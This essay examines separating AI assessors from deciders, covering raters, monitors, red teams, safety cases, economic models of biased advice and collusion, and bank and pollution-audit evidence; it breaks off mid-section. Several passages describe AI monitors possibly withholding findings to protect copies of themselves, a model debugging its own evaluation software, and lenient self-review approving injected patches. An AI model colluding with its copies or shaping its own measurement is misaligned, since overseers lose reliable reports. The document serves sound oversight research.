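# Separating the assessment of AI systems from the decisions based on it

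## Who assesses, who decides, and what a split is meant to prevent

Companies that develop large AI models judge them repeatedly, during training, while the models run, and before release. Often one party makes the judgment and another acts on it. An assessor is the person, team or model that judges an AI system or its output. A decider is the person, team or program with authority to act on that judgment. The arrangement is a split when the assessor and decider are different parties, and a party that does both jobs holds a fused role. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a split for a proposed class of licensed outside evaluators, whose findings are "evidence, not verdicts". Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from those findings. Inside an AI company, the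 same split occurs at four points in the life of a model.

### Four pairs of roles, from training to release

A newly trained language model imitates its training data, including the harmful text in it. To improve the model, developers show human raters several answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. They then train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences and use its scores to adjust the language model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies seldom run it only once and keep revising the ratings, the reward model and the safety policies. In this process, the raters assess the model's answers, while the engineers who combine the ratings and train on them make the decisions.

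How freely designers may decide depends on the role their raters play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers may overrule any rating they think is wrong. Raters can provide evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true or whether a community would find it offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence act irrationally, but the decision is still theirs. Or raters can have authority as a representative sample of the public. Their ratings then give the designers reason to act even where the designers disagree, so part of the decision belongs to the raters. How a company checks its raters is one clue to which role it intends. If it scores them against answers its own designers wrote, Coyne argues, it is using them to extend its designers'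 judgment.

Developers may use a model inside the company before releasing it to the public. During internal use and after release, a monitor, which can be a person or a program, flags suspect behaviour, such as a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) copying files it has no reason to open. A flag reviewer, called an auditor in some of the literature, then investigates. Whoever has the authority to pause the agent or cut off its access decides whether to do so. In a small team, that person may also be the flag reviewer.

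Before release, a red team of people or models tries to make the system fail, for example by coaxing it into helping with a weapon. Its findings go to executives or a committee, who release the model, hold it back or order more safeguards. Many developers have tied this decision to thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they have promised to act. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that nine of twelve developers' published policies set capability thresholds and that nine set conditions for halting deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded an Anthropic policy under which a capability report went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final decision.

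The last point is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. In those industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case accompanies a system from the start of development until its retirement. The developer's staff write the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company tests whether the argument holds. Unlike in the other pairs, both the author and the reviewer assess, and a third party decides whether to deploy. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), that party needs to know from the assessors how much confidence the claim deserves and where the main remaining doubts lie.

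A developer and outside reviewers can both assess an AI system while it remains unclear who makes decisions based on their assessments. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They found substantial gaps in the argument, but could not establish whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise, so it is unclear whose decision the gaps should have changed.

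### Motivated reasoning, collusion and lag

Motivated reasoning is interpreting evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants, without intending to deceive. Suppose a team has worked on a model for six months and, two days before launch, a test for dangerous capabilities gives a borderline score. The team checks the questions, correctly finds that two are ambiguous, and releases the model. Nobody has lied, but the team would not have checked the questions if the score had been comfortably low.

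Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe the pressures behind such cases. A developer pursues capability, speed and market position while judging whether its own system is too risky to release. Safety teams face pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early, and members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves. Barrett and colleagues tried to counter the bias in the DeepMind case by setting out to show that the system was unsafe. Setting one motive against another is useful, but it doesn't make anyone neutral.

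Collusion is cooperation between an assessor and the party it assesses, or between assessors, to hide or distort a finding. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent it watches might recognise the agent's work as that of another copy of itself and withhold its findings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis about powerful systems in *Self-Attribution Bias*, and distinguish it from an unplanned leniency that they measured.

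Separating assessment from decision affects motivated reasoning and collusion differently. It weakens motivated reasoning because the person who reads the evidence no longer has a stake in the launch. The decider still has one, and may explain a finding away as readily as the team would have. But if the decider goes against the assessor's finding, which is called an override, somebody can at least compare the two positions later. Protection against collusion depends on the decider knowing enough to examine the basis for the finding, and doing so. A decider who signs whatever arrives will not stop two parties who are hiding something. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that deciders must understand a case well enough to answer for the outcome. They warn that haste and AI-written documents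 can now produce a safety case without the understanding that writing one used to require.

The main drawback of a split is lag, the time between a finding becoming available and somebody acting on it. A party that both assesses and decides can act at once, while a separate decider has to receive the finding, understand it and perhaps send it out for review. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a committee's study of Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s, the US Air Force had seen this pattern in its software projects, where findings came back later the further the assessors were from the developers' daily work.

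An AI model can be replaced before its review is finished. The outside review of the DeepMind case took six people about one day a week for three months. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at the leading companies at about two months, so the next model would appear before a review at that pace ended. But on most days of those three months, nobody was working on the review. The work came to about four person-months, which six people working full time could do in three weeks. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster cycle is possible, and their review was a single round, with no reply from the developer and no second look.

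### Five respects in which roles can be separate

An assessor can be separate from the decider or the developer in five respects: people, pay, reporting line, information and model weights. Decades ago, engineers worked out the first three, which a National Academies committee called technical, financial and managerial independence. NASA's current software handbook keeps all three in its requirement *SWE-141*.

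Assessors are separate if they took no part in building the system. The committee wanted separate assessors because newcomers find subtle errors that the developers' own tests miss. It also wanted assessors to bring their own tools, since a fault in a shared tool can hide the same error from both developers and assessors.

Separate pay means that somebody outside the development team controls the assessor's budget. Pay can bias findings in either direction, so Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Under a related rule from the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an organisation that provides services to a developer should not audit that developer later. In AI, the budget also includes computing power and access to the model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues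 studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the infrastructure it ran on had at most partial independence.

With a separate reporting line, the assessor chooses what to test, how and when, and answers to a manager who does not run the development. The committee thought such a team would be most effective if it reported its findings to the developers and their management at the same time. Neither group could then soften the findings before the other saw them.

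Information is harder to separate, because an assessor with none from the developer would know too little to judge the system. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the evaluator with the best access to the evidence may be the least independent of the outcome. A workable compromise is to share facts but not conclusions. An assessor needs the developer's logs, test results and access to its staff, but can do without the developer's interpretation of the evidence, at least at first. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to work out for themselves how a system could cause harm before they read the developer's account. Test results also need to be kept out of training and model selection. Developers who train on a test's results, or use them to choose between model versions, make the test less reliable, so some keep a held-out check that they use for neither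 purpose.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. They matter when the assessor is also an AI. Two evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this point about that model's evaluators. A less visible overlap occurs when a model is used to work on its own test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published with the model in February 2026, has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, the company had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, and acknowledged that a model with unintended goals could have influenced its own measurement this way.

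Different job titles don't guarantee any of the five. For example, an engineer might have a coding agent write a patch and then, in the same conversation, ask it to review the patch before it goes into the product. The patch has an author and a reviewer, but the same engineer set up both, the same budget pays for both, and the same manager answers for both. The reviewer also has exactly the same information and weights as the author.

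Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches either in a fresh conversation, where the patch was presented as coming from the user, or in the conversation that had produced it. In a fresh conversation, models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. When a model rated its patch in the same response that contained it, the figure was 89%. In another setting, a patch that had followed a malicious instruction planted in the code was five times as likely to be approved when the reviewer was in effect looking at its own work. The models were of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 generation, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. Little separation was needed to avoid the effect. The writer and reviewer still shared people, pay, reporting line and weights, and the fresh conversation changed only what the reviewer had in front of it.

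Human reviewers can be almost as close to the work. The National Academies committee described "embedded" verification teams, who used the developers' checklists, attended the same meetings and reported to the same managers. It credited them with none of its three kinds of independence and warned that they might unconsciously approve a group's bad decisions. Their advantage was quick feedback. (The embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 share only the name: they are outside organisations with employee-like access.)

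### Second assessors, transparency, vetoes and control

Adding a second assessor is useful if that assessor is independent, but it does not by itself separate assessment from decision. Two raters can score the same answer, or two teams can test the same model, and one of them may still make the decision alone.

Transparency also changes who can see the finding but not who assesses or decides. A company can publish every detail of a process in which one team assessed and released its own model, and it can separate the two roles in complete secrecy. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in the most capable systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret.

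An assessor with a veto is already partly a decider, with the power to stop a release but not to approve one. A red team that can block a release doesn't have to persuade anyone, so its findings can be acted on sooner. But it also has to answer for the consequences of any delay, which gives it a stake in what it finds.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, which roughly matches the difference between reporting and stopping. Control acts before or during operation, through technical limits or a person who can intervene or shut the system down. Oversight belongs to management and governance, or comes after the fact, or both. The paper's account of control starts from an older definition in management research, the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which plainly covers a veto. Its examples of oversight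 include red-teaming and anomaly flags, which don't prevent harm until somebody uses control to act on the results.

Assessors, then, mostly carry out oversight, and a decider needs some means of control. The roles don't always match these categories. A release committee is a decider, but under this scheme it belongs to governance, and control begins with whoever withholds access to the model. A program that blocks an action in the same instant as it flags it is both assessor and decider. Combining the roles may be the only workable choice for some risks because, as Manheim and Homewood point out, control fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand the problem and react.

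## Deciding whether a split is worth its cost

A developer usually has days or weeks to make a release decision, unlike when responding to a sudden harm, so it can either have one team assess the system and make the decision or split the two roles. The split is worthwhile if the separate decider's readiness to act on bad results outweighs the delay and the loss of first-hand knowledge.

### A break-even calculation

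Suppose a developer tests a finished model for a dangerous capability. If the test raises no alarm, the developer releases the model. If the test raises an alarm, somebody either holds the model back or dismisses the alarm and releases the model. A team that both tests the model and decides whether to release it will dismiss some share of the alarms if it wants to ship. A separate decision-maker may dismiss fewer alarms but takes longer.

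| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q | chance that the system is dangerous | 0.05 |
| s | chance of an alarm if the system is dangerous | 0.8 |
| f | chance of an alarm if the system is safe | 0.1 |
| H | harm from releasing a dangerous system | 100 |
| B | benefit from releasing a safe system | 2 |
| m | share of alarms the fused team dismisses | 0.5 |
| o | share of alarms the separate decider dismisses | 0 to 0.5 |
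| w | weeks the split adds | to be found |
| d | cost of each week of delay | 0.5 |

H, B and d share one unit, such as millions of dollars. A true alarm occurs with probability qs, and acting on it avoids H. A false alarm occurs with probability (1 − q)f, and acting on it forfeits B. Compared with ignoring every alarm, acting on every alarm therefore gains qsH − (1 − q)fB per release on average. The separate decider acts on an extra share of alarms, m − o, and the delay costs wd. The split pays if

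(m − o)[qsH − (1 − q)fB] > wd

In the example, the avoided harm is 4 and the forfeited benefit is 0.19, so the bracket is 3.81. A decider who never dismisses an alarm gains half of that, about 1.9, which offsets roughly 3.8 weeks of delay. If the decider dismisses 40% of alarms, the gain is 0.38, which offsets less than one week. If the decider dismisses as many as the fused team did, the split is never worthwhile, however short the delay. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real model.

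The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took three months of part-time work. At that pace, a split would fail the test in this example even if the decider never dismissed an alarm. It would pass if the same work were done full time in three weeks.

The result also depends heavily on q. If one system in a hundred were dangerous, instead of one in twenty, the strictest decider could take only about four days. Below about one in 400, acting on alarms would lose more in benefits than it prevented in harm, so a split would do damage even if it took no time.

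A split that does better than the fused team may still be worse than not releasing the model. In the example, releasing only when the test raises no alarm is worth 0.71 on average, which is 1.71 in benefits less 1 for the dangerous systems that the test misses. The fused team turns this into a loss of about 1.2 by dismissing alarms. The strictest decider keeps the 0.71, but a delay of 1.4 weeks cancels this gain. If the delay is between 1.4 and 3.8 weeks, the split is better than the fused team but worse than not releasing the model.

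The developer can reduce the delay by involving the separate decider only after an alarm. Alarms occur in 13.5% of releases in the example, so the average loss from each added week falls from 0.5 to about 0.07. Even the decider who dismisses 40% of alarms could then take more than five weeks, and the split would still be worthwhile. But under this arrangement the people running the test decide what counts as an alarm, and a team that wants to launch could rationalize a pass at that stage instead. To prevent this, the developer would have to set the pass mark before the results come in.

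A developer can estimate m and o if it logs every alarm and what happened to it. A high dismissal rate does not prove bias, because about 70% of the alarms in the example are false. The formula also assumes that people dismiss true and false alarms at the same rate, and a team that knows its system well might do better. Suppose the fused team dismisses 20% of true alarms and 60% of false ones, while a less informed outside decider dismisses 30% of both. The split then loses 0.46 per release before counting any delay, mostly because the outside decider lets more dangerous systems through. The problem in that case is the decider's lack of knowledge, and the obvious remedy is for the assessor to explain what the alarm means.

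### What a decider loses by only taking advice

An assessor's explanation may reflect the assessor's own aims. Economists call a report cheap talk if it is free to send and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

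In a standard version of the model, the right level of restriction for an AI system is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the assessor knows the right level. The decider's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the right one. The assessor wants the level to be higher than the right one by a fixed amount b, the bias, and both parties know this.

An exact report would not be credible, because if the decider believed it, an assessor who saw 0.4 and had a bias of 0.1 would report 0.5. A report that gives only an interval can be credible, because the assessor could exaggerate only by reporting a much higher interval, which would lead to more restriction than even the assessor wants. At the boundary between two intervals, the assessor must be indifferent between the two resulting decisions, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, where b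 is the bias. N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so the bias limits how much the assessor can convey.

With a bias of 0.1, two intervals fit, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The decider picks the midpoint of whichever interval the assessor reports. The lower interval is narrower because a report that the system needs little restriction goes against the assessor's bias, so the decider can take it more literally.

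If the assessor makes the decision instead, it will reflect everything known about the system but always overshoot by b, giving the decider a loss of b². If the assessor only advises, the decider's average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, where N is the largest number of intervals that fits.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Loss if the assessor advises | Loss if the assessor decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
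| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.1, the decider's loss is three times as large from taking advice as from handing over the decision. At 0.3, the report conveys nothing, but the decider does slightly better by choosing 0.5 than by handing over the decision. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found more generally that handing over control is better than asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the decider's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decider worse off than handing over control completely, except when the conflict is extreme. For a developer with a competent and only slightly biased safety team, these results are an argument for a fused role.

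The argument applies only to cheap talk, meaning claims the decider can't check, and AI assessors can often support their claims with logs and test results. It also assumes that the decider knows how biased the assessor is. When the decider doesn't, advice can be better than handing over control, according to earlier work by Ottaviani cited in *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014).

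Deciders can also improve the advice they receive by giving up some of their options. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) studied a decider who cannot promise how to respond to a report but can rule out some decisions beforehand. At the bias of 0.3, ordinary advice is worthless. But if the decider can choose only 0.34 or 0.66, the assessor recommends the lower level whenever the right level is below 0.2, since 0.66 would be too strict even for the assessor. The decider's average loss falls to 0.058, which is lower than from either deciding alone or handing over control. Both permitted levels are higher than the decider would like after hearing the report, and this concession makes the assessor willing to be informative. A developer that fixes its possible responses to a test before seeing the result makes a similar commitment, provided it can't add another response later.

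Dessein's result also takes the assessor's knowledge as given, whereas real assessors choose what to test. In Deimen and Szalay's *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (2016), an expert chooses how much to learn about questions that matter to the decider and questions that matter to the expert. An expert with the power to decide studies only the second kind. An expert who must persuade the decider has a reason to study both, because the decider discounts advice based on one-sided research. In this model, the decider always prefers to keep the decision. This requires the decider to see what the expert investigated, though not what the expert found. Assessors of AI systems should therefore give the decider a full list of their tests, including those that turned up nothing.

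*Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) summarises a model by Dewatripont and Tirole in which investigators can be rewarded only according to the final decision. An investigator who has found a good argument for a project has no reason to look for one against it, because finding both would lead to no decision and a smaller reward. Two investigators, one on each side, search harder than one. This supports having a red team whose only job is to find failures, although Laffont notes that the loss of coordination may outweigh the benefit.

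### Decisions with only two options

Many release decisions are closer to yes or no than to a choice along a scale, which changes Dessein's comparison. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen modelled a decider who must accept or reject a project of unknown quality, with advice from an expert who leans towards acceptance. If the decider has no other information and the expert's bias is small, asking the expert for advice leads to the same outcome as letting the expert decide.

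The release example shows why. Suppose an adviser sees a safety score s between 0 and 1, whose probability density is proportional to s for safe systems and to 1 − s for dangerous ones. With q = 0.05, H = 100 and B = 2, a decider who could see the score would release systems scoring above about 0.72. An adviser who values a safe release at 4 instead of 2 recommends release above about 0.57. The decider, who hears only the recommendation, still does best to follow it because systems scoring above 0.57 are safe enough on average, so the adviser gets the same result as by deciding alone.

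Once the adviser values a safe release at more than about 6.5, the adviser recommends release so readily that the decider ignores the advice and never releases. Never releasing is still better for the decider than letting the adviser choose. With two options, asking for advice is therefore never worse for the decider than handing over the decision, as long as asking adds no delay.

Garfagnini and colleagues found that deciders who have evidence of their own should keep the decision. They can then combine their evidence with the adviser's, and they gain more if the adviser can express degrees of support. Assessors should therefore be free to say "probably safe, with doubts" instead of only pass or fail.

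In the same model, requiring both parties to approve a release is worse for the decider than taking advice, because an adviser can be less careful when its approval takes effect only if the decider also approves. But a second approval also catches honest mistakes. Laffont uses a model by Sah and Stiglitz in which reviewers err but do not act strategically. In the symbols used above, requiring two approvals is better than letting either reviewer approve alone if qs(1 − s)H > (1 − q)f(1 − f)B. In the release example, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 0.17, so two approvals are clearly better. The calculation assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which may not be true of two AI models.

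### When the decider is the biased party

In all these models, a good outcome means one that is good for the decider. The usual worry about AI companies is that the executives who decide want to release too much, while the assessor may be fairly neutral. In that case, the losses that matter are the public's, which changes the comparison.

Suppose, on the same scale of restrictions, that the assessor wants what is best for the public and the decider wants a level that is 0.1 too low. They disagree by as much as before, so a well-meaning assessor has as much reason to exaggerate as a self-interested one. The decider knows this, and the assessor can again convey only two intervals. The public's average loss is 0.041, of which 0.031 comes from the vague report and 0.010 from the decider's bias. If the assessor could prove every finding, the loss would fall to 0.010. If the assessor made the decision,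 it would fall to zero. So when the decider is biased, the case for giving the assessor authority no longer depends on the size of the conflict.

A private report can inform a biased decider, but it can't change what the decider wants. How much this matters depends on how much of the harm the company would bear. In the release example, the chance that the system is dangerous after an alarm is about 30%. A company that gets the full benefit of 2 but expects to bear less than 4.75 of the 100 units of harm will release anyway, even if it believes the report, because it still expects to gain. If it expects to bear between 4.75 and 38, it would release an untested system but hold back after an alarm, so a private report protects the public. Liability and insurance affect this share, so they partly determine whether internal testing changes the company's decision.

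Because of motivated reasoning, even a decider who would want to stop may misread the evidence. The decider has more reason to take the report seriously if a court or regulator might read it later than if it will stay private.

A decision-maker who expects to be biased can give up the decision in advance. Laffont describes a government that knows it will not be able to resist a merger, so it hands the decision to a competition agency whose staff have reasons to favour competition. An AI company could similarly give a safety officer or an outside body the final say before it knows which models will fail which tests. This only works if the company cannot take the authority back after an unwelcome finding.

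### Paying for silence

The problems discussed so far involve an assessor who shades a report or a decider who misuses it. Collusion is a separate problem. The central theme of *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and the flow of information. In this type of model, a supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the supervised party. The supervisor can hide this evidence but not forge it, and hides it when a side payment is worth more than the reward for reporting.

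Suppose a finding would block a release worth 2 to a developer. The developer will pay the assessor up to 2 to keep the finding quiet. If disguising the payment uses up half its value, the assessor receives at most 1, and any reward for reporting above 1 prevents the deal. An organisation can therefore discourage collusion by rewarding reports, reducing what the developer gains from silence, or making payments harder to disguise. A promise of future work may be enough to buy silence without any money changing hands.

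*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model to cases where the supervisor takes a payment to stop looking. This kind of collusion is harder to detect afterwards because there is no finding to suppress. For example, an evaluator might quietly drop a test from its plan at a developer's request.

Dividing supervision among several parties makes collusion harder, as *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed for regulators. Each regulator has less discretion to exchange for bribes. Each also knows only part of what the others know, which makes secret agreements less efficient. A regulator who reports honestly makes it harder for the others to collude, so the government can prevent collusion at lower cost.

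Laffont later said the main weakness of such arguments is their assumption that the separate regulators will not collude. If they cooperate perfectly, they are equivalent to one regulator. Giving them different information makes cooperation harder, though he warned that needing such precautions reduces the value of separation. He also pointed out that parties who supervise each other can easily trade leniency. Two AI developers that tested each other's models would be in that position.

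Another kind of split puts one monitor before an accident and another after it. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models a firm that can save money by neglecting safety. An inspector may discover the neglect before an accident, and an investigator may discover it afterwards. If one body does both jobs, the firm can buy its silence with modest payments whatever happens. If the investigator is separate and honest, the investigation may expose a payment to the inspector. The firm then has to make larger payments, concentrated in the cases where no investigation succeeds, and larger payments are harder to disguise.

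For example, suppose silence is worth 0.5 to the firm and a payment of x is worth x − x²/2 to the inspector. If one body both inspects and investigates, it needs a reward of at least 0.375 to stay honest. If a separate investigator would expose the payment one time in five, the firm can offer 0.625 in the remaining cases, which is worth 0.344 to the inspector on average, so the reward can be 8% smaller. Hiriart and colleagues proved that separation has this advantage at any given rates of inspection and investigation. This advantage disappears if large payments are proportionally no harder to disguise than small ones. If the firm might bribe the investigator too, the investigator also needs a reward, and separation is better only when the inspector is likely enough to find something.

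In the same model, separation has no advantage if the monitors are honest, and there is no reason to pay for an investigation after an accident. The second monitor is useful only because the first might be corrupt. Hiriart and colleagues give the example of Canada's Department of Transport, which set aviation safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed carriers and also investigated accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. For an AI company, the equivalent would be to keep whoever approved an AI model for release from leading the investigation if that model later causes harm.

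### Assumptions that fail for AI developers

In these models of collusion, a principal, usually a government, sets the supervisor's reward and decides who supervises what. An AI developer often hires its own assessors, pays them and controls their access to the model. The assessors' reward for reporting problems is then set by the party that gains most if they don't report them. Splitting the work between two evaluators does little to prevent collusion if both need the same developer's permission to test its next model.

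The models also assume that a monitor either learns the truth or learns nothing. AI evaluations usually produce something in between, such as a borderline score or a failure that testers can't reproduce. An assessor can interpret such a result generously without taking a payment or believing they are doing anything wrong. Higher rewards for reporting would not reliably fix this and might encourage assessors to exaggerate.

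It is also unclear whether larger favours are harder to hide. A bribe has to come out of somebody's budget, but continued access or the prospect of a job can be worth a great deal and leaves no trace for an investigator to find. This removes much of the advantage that Hiriart and colleagues found in separate monitors. Their model also relies on an investigation after the accident, which requires people to notice the accident and trace it to the system.

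An AI model acting as an assessor may withhold findings even without a side payment, for example to protect another copy of itself. Rewards for reporting work by offering more than the side payment, and in this case there would be no payment to exceed.

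## What splits have done in other fields

Models can predict when separating assessment from decision should help, but researchers can measure the benefit only in organisations that have tried it. Banks, pollution regulators, courts, US health and environmental agencies and air-safety bodies have all split the two roles, some for decades. The evidence ranges from a randomised trial to the opinions of expert committees.

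### Mortgages that need a second approval

A loan officer who earns more by lending more has a reason to overlook a borrower's problems. Many banks leave that incentive in place but give the final decision on risky loans to a risk manager, who gets a fixed salary and takes the blame for defaults. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) measured the effect of this split at a large European bank, using 76,372 mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011.

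Loan officers met the applicants and entered their details. The bank's software then calculated the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, and rated the borrower from 1 (safest) to 8 (the riskiest the bank would consider). The loan officer could approve the safer applications alone. For the others, about 11% of the total, a risk manager who never met the applicants read the file, questioned the loan officer by email or telephone, and decided. The loan officer therefore both assessed and decided on the safer applications, but only assessed the riskier ones.

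Berg compared borrowers on either side of the cutoff. In May 2009 the bank tightened its rule for loans of 90% to 100% of a home's value, so that borrowers rated 6 or worse needed a risk manager's approval, while borrowers rated 5 still did not. The table gives the share of these loans that defaulted within two years.

| Date of application | Rating 5 | Rating 6 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2008 to April 2009 | 9.36% (loan officer decides) | 14.15% (loan officer decides) |
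| May 2009 to September 2011 | 4.36% (loan officer decides) | 2.54% (risk manager decides) |

The riskier borrowers defaulted more often than the safer ones before the change and less often after it. Allowing for the trend in defaults on each side of the cutoff, Berg estimated that the risk manager's involvement cut the odds of default by about two thirds. Defaults fell across the whole bank as the economy recovered, so he also compared the loan categories that the new rule affected with those it did not, before and after May 2009, and estimated that the odds fell by almost 60%.

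Loan officers could try to avoid the risk manager by changing the numbers they entered. The bank's system recorded every version, so Berg could repeat the analysis using the first numbers entered. The estimated reduction in defaults shrank only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

A bank can also reduce defaults by turning away good customers. Risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they reviewed, but only 28% of those they reviewed ended in a loan, compared with 43% of the others. Berg concluded that the rejected loans would probably have lost money, and a rough calculation supports him. If risk managers halved a default rate of 5% by turning away a third of applicants, 10% of those turned away would have defaulted over two years. If they did it by turning away a fifth, 15% would have. The bank expected to recover about 70% of a defaulted loan by selling the home, so it would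 have lost roughly 1.5% to 2.3% a year on these borrowers, more than its margin of about 1%.

Greater expertise among risk managers does not seem to explain the result, because they made as much difference to experienced loan officers' decisions as to inexperienced officers' decisions. The test is indirect, because Berg did not compare the risk managers' own experience. In slides for a 2014 talk, Berg likened them to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church's process for naming saints, who knows no more than the others but has a different incentive. The devil's advocate rarely defeats a candidate, because the prospect of opposition keeps the other side careful. The findings fit Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for giving two investigators opposite goals.

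Risk managers usually decided within a day or two. An AI developer would find it harder to get the same benefit. The bank made thousands of similar loans, learned within two years which had failed, and bore the losses itself because it kept its mortgages. A developer makes a few release decisions a year and may never learn whether a model it held back was dangerous, and other people would bear much of any harm.

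### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A bank employs both its loan officers and its risk managers, so it can set their incentives against each other. An outside assessor, however, may depend on the company it assesses. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must have an auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state's pollution board, which can fine or close the plants. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

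The rules already barred an auditor from working for the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But the board considered the reports unreliable and gave most of them only a formal review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the board. They randomly placed 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half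 of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits, so they concealed about two thirds of the violations.

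The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported violations more often under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

More truthful reports also led plants to pollute less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. A few plants with extreme readings under the old system raised this estimate, and capping the extremes lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

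Because Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a bundle, we cannot tell from the trial which ones produced the results. The researchers expected the changes to depend on one another. A central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and the fee had to cover the cost of measuring for random assignment to achieve much. Paying for accuracy probably had a separate effect, because pollution readings in the auditors' reports rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But it began for all auditors under the new system at once, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial.

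Both systems already split the work between an auditor who measured and a board that decided. The trial changed how much the auditor depended on the plant. When an AI developer hires and pays its evaluators, they work under terms closer to Gujarat's old system, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, developers also largely control which results become public. The trial is a strong reason to change those terms, but it leaves open who should pay AI evaluators instead.

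Rechecking worked in Gujarat because a second laboratory could sample the same chimney or outlet and expect a similar number. A second team can repeat an AI capability test in much the same way if it has the same version of the model, the same prompts and the same tools, but the team cannot remeasure a written argument that a model is safe. The pollution board also used its powers, cutting off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. A board without that power might have received more honest reports and seen no fall in pollution.

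### Experts hired by one side

Gujarat's auditors had financial reasons to misreport and must often have known that they were doing it. Assessors can also lean towards a client without noticing. In US courts, the prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess an offender, and a judge or jury weighs the two reports. Opposing experts often each favour the side that hired them, but this could be because lawyers choose experts who already share their view.

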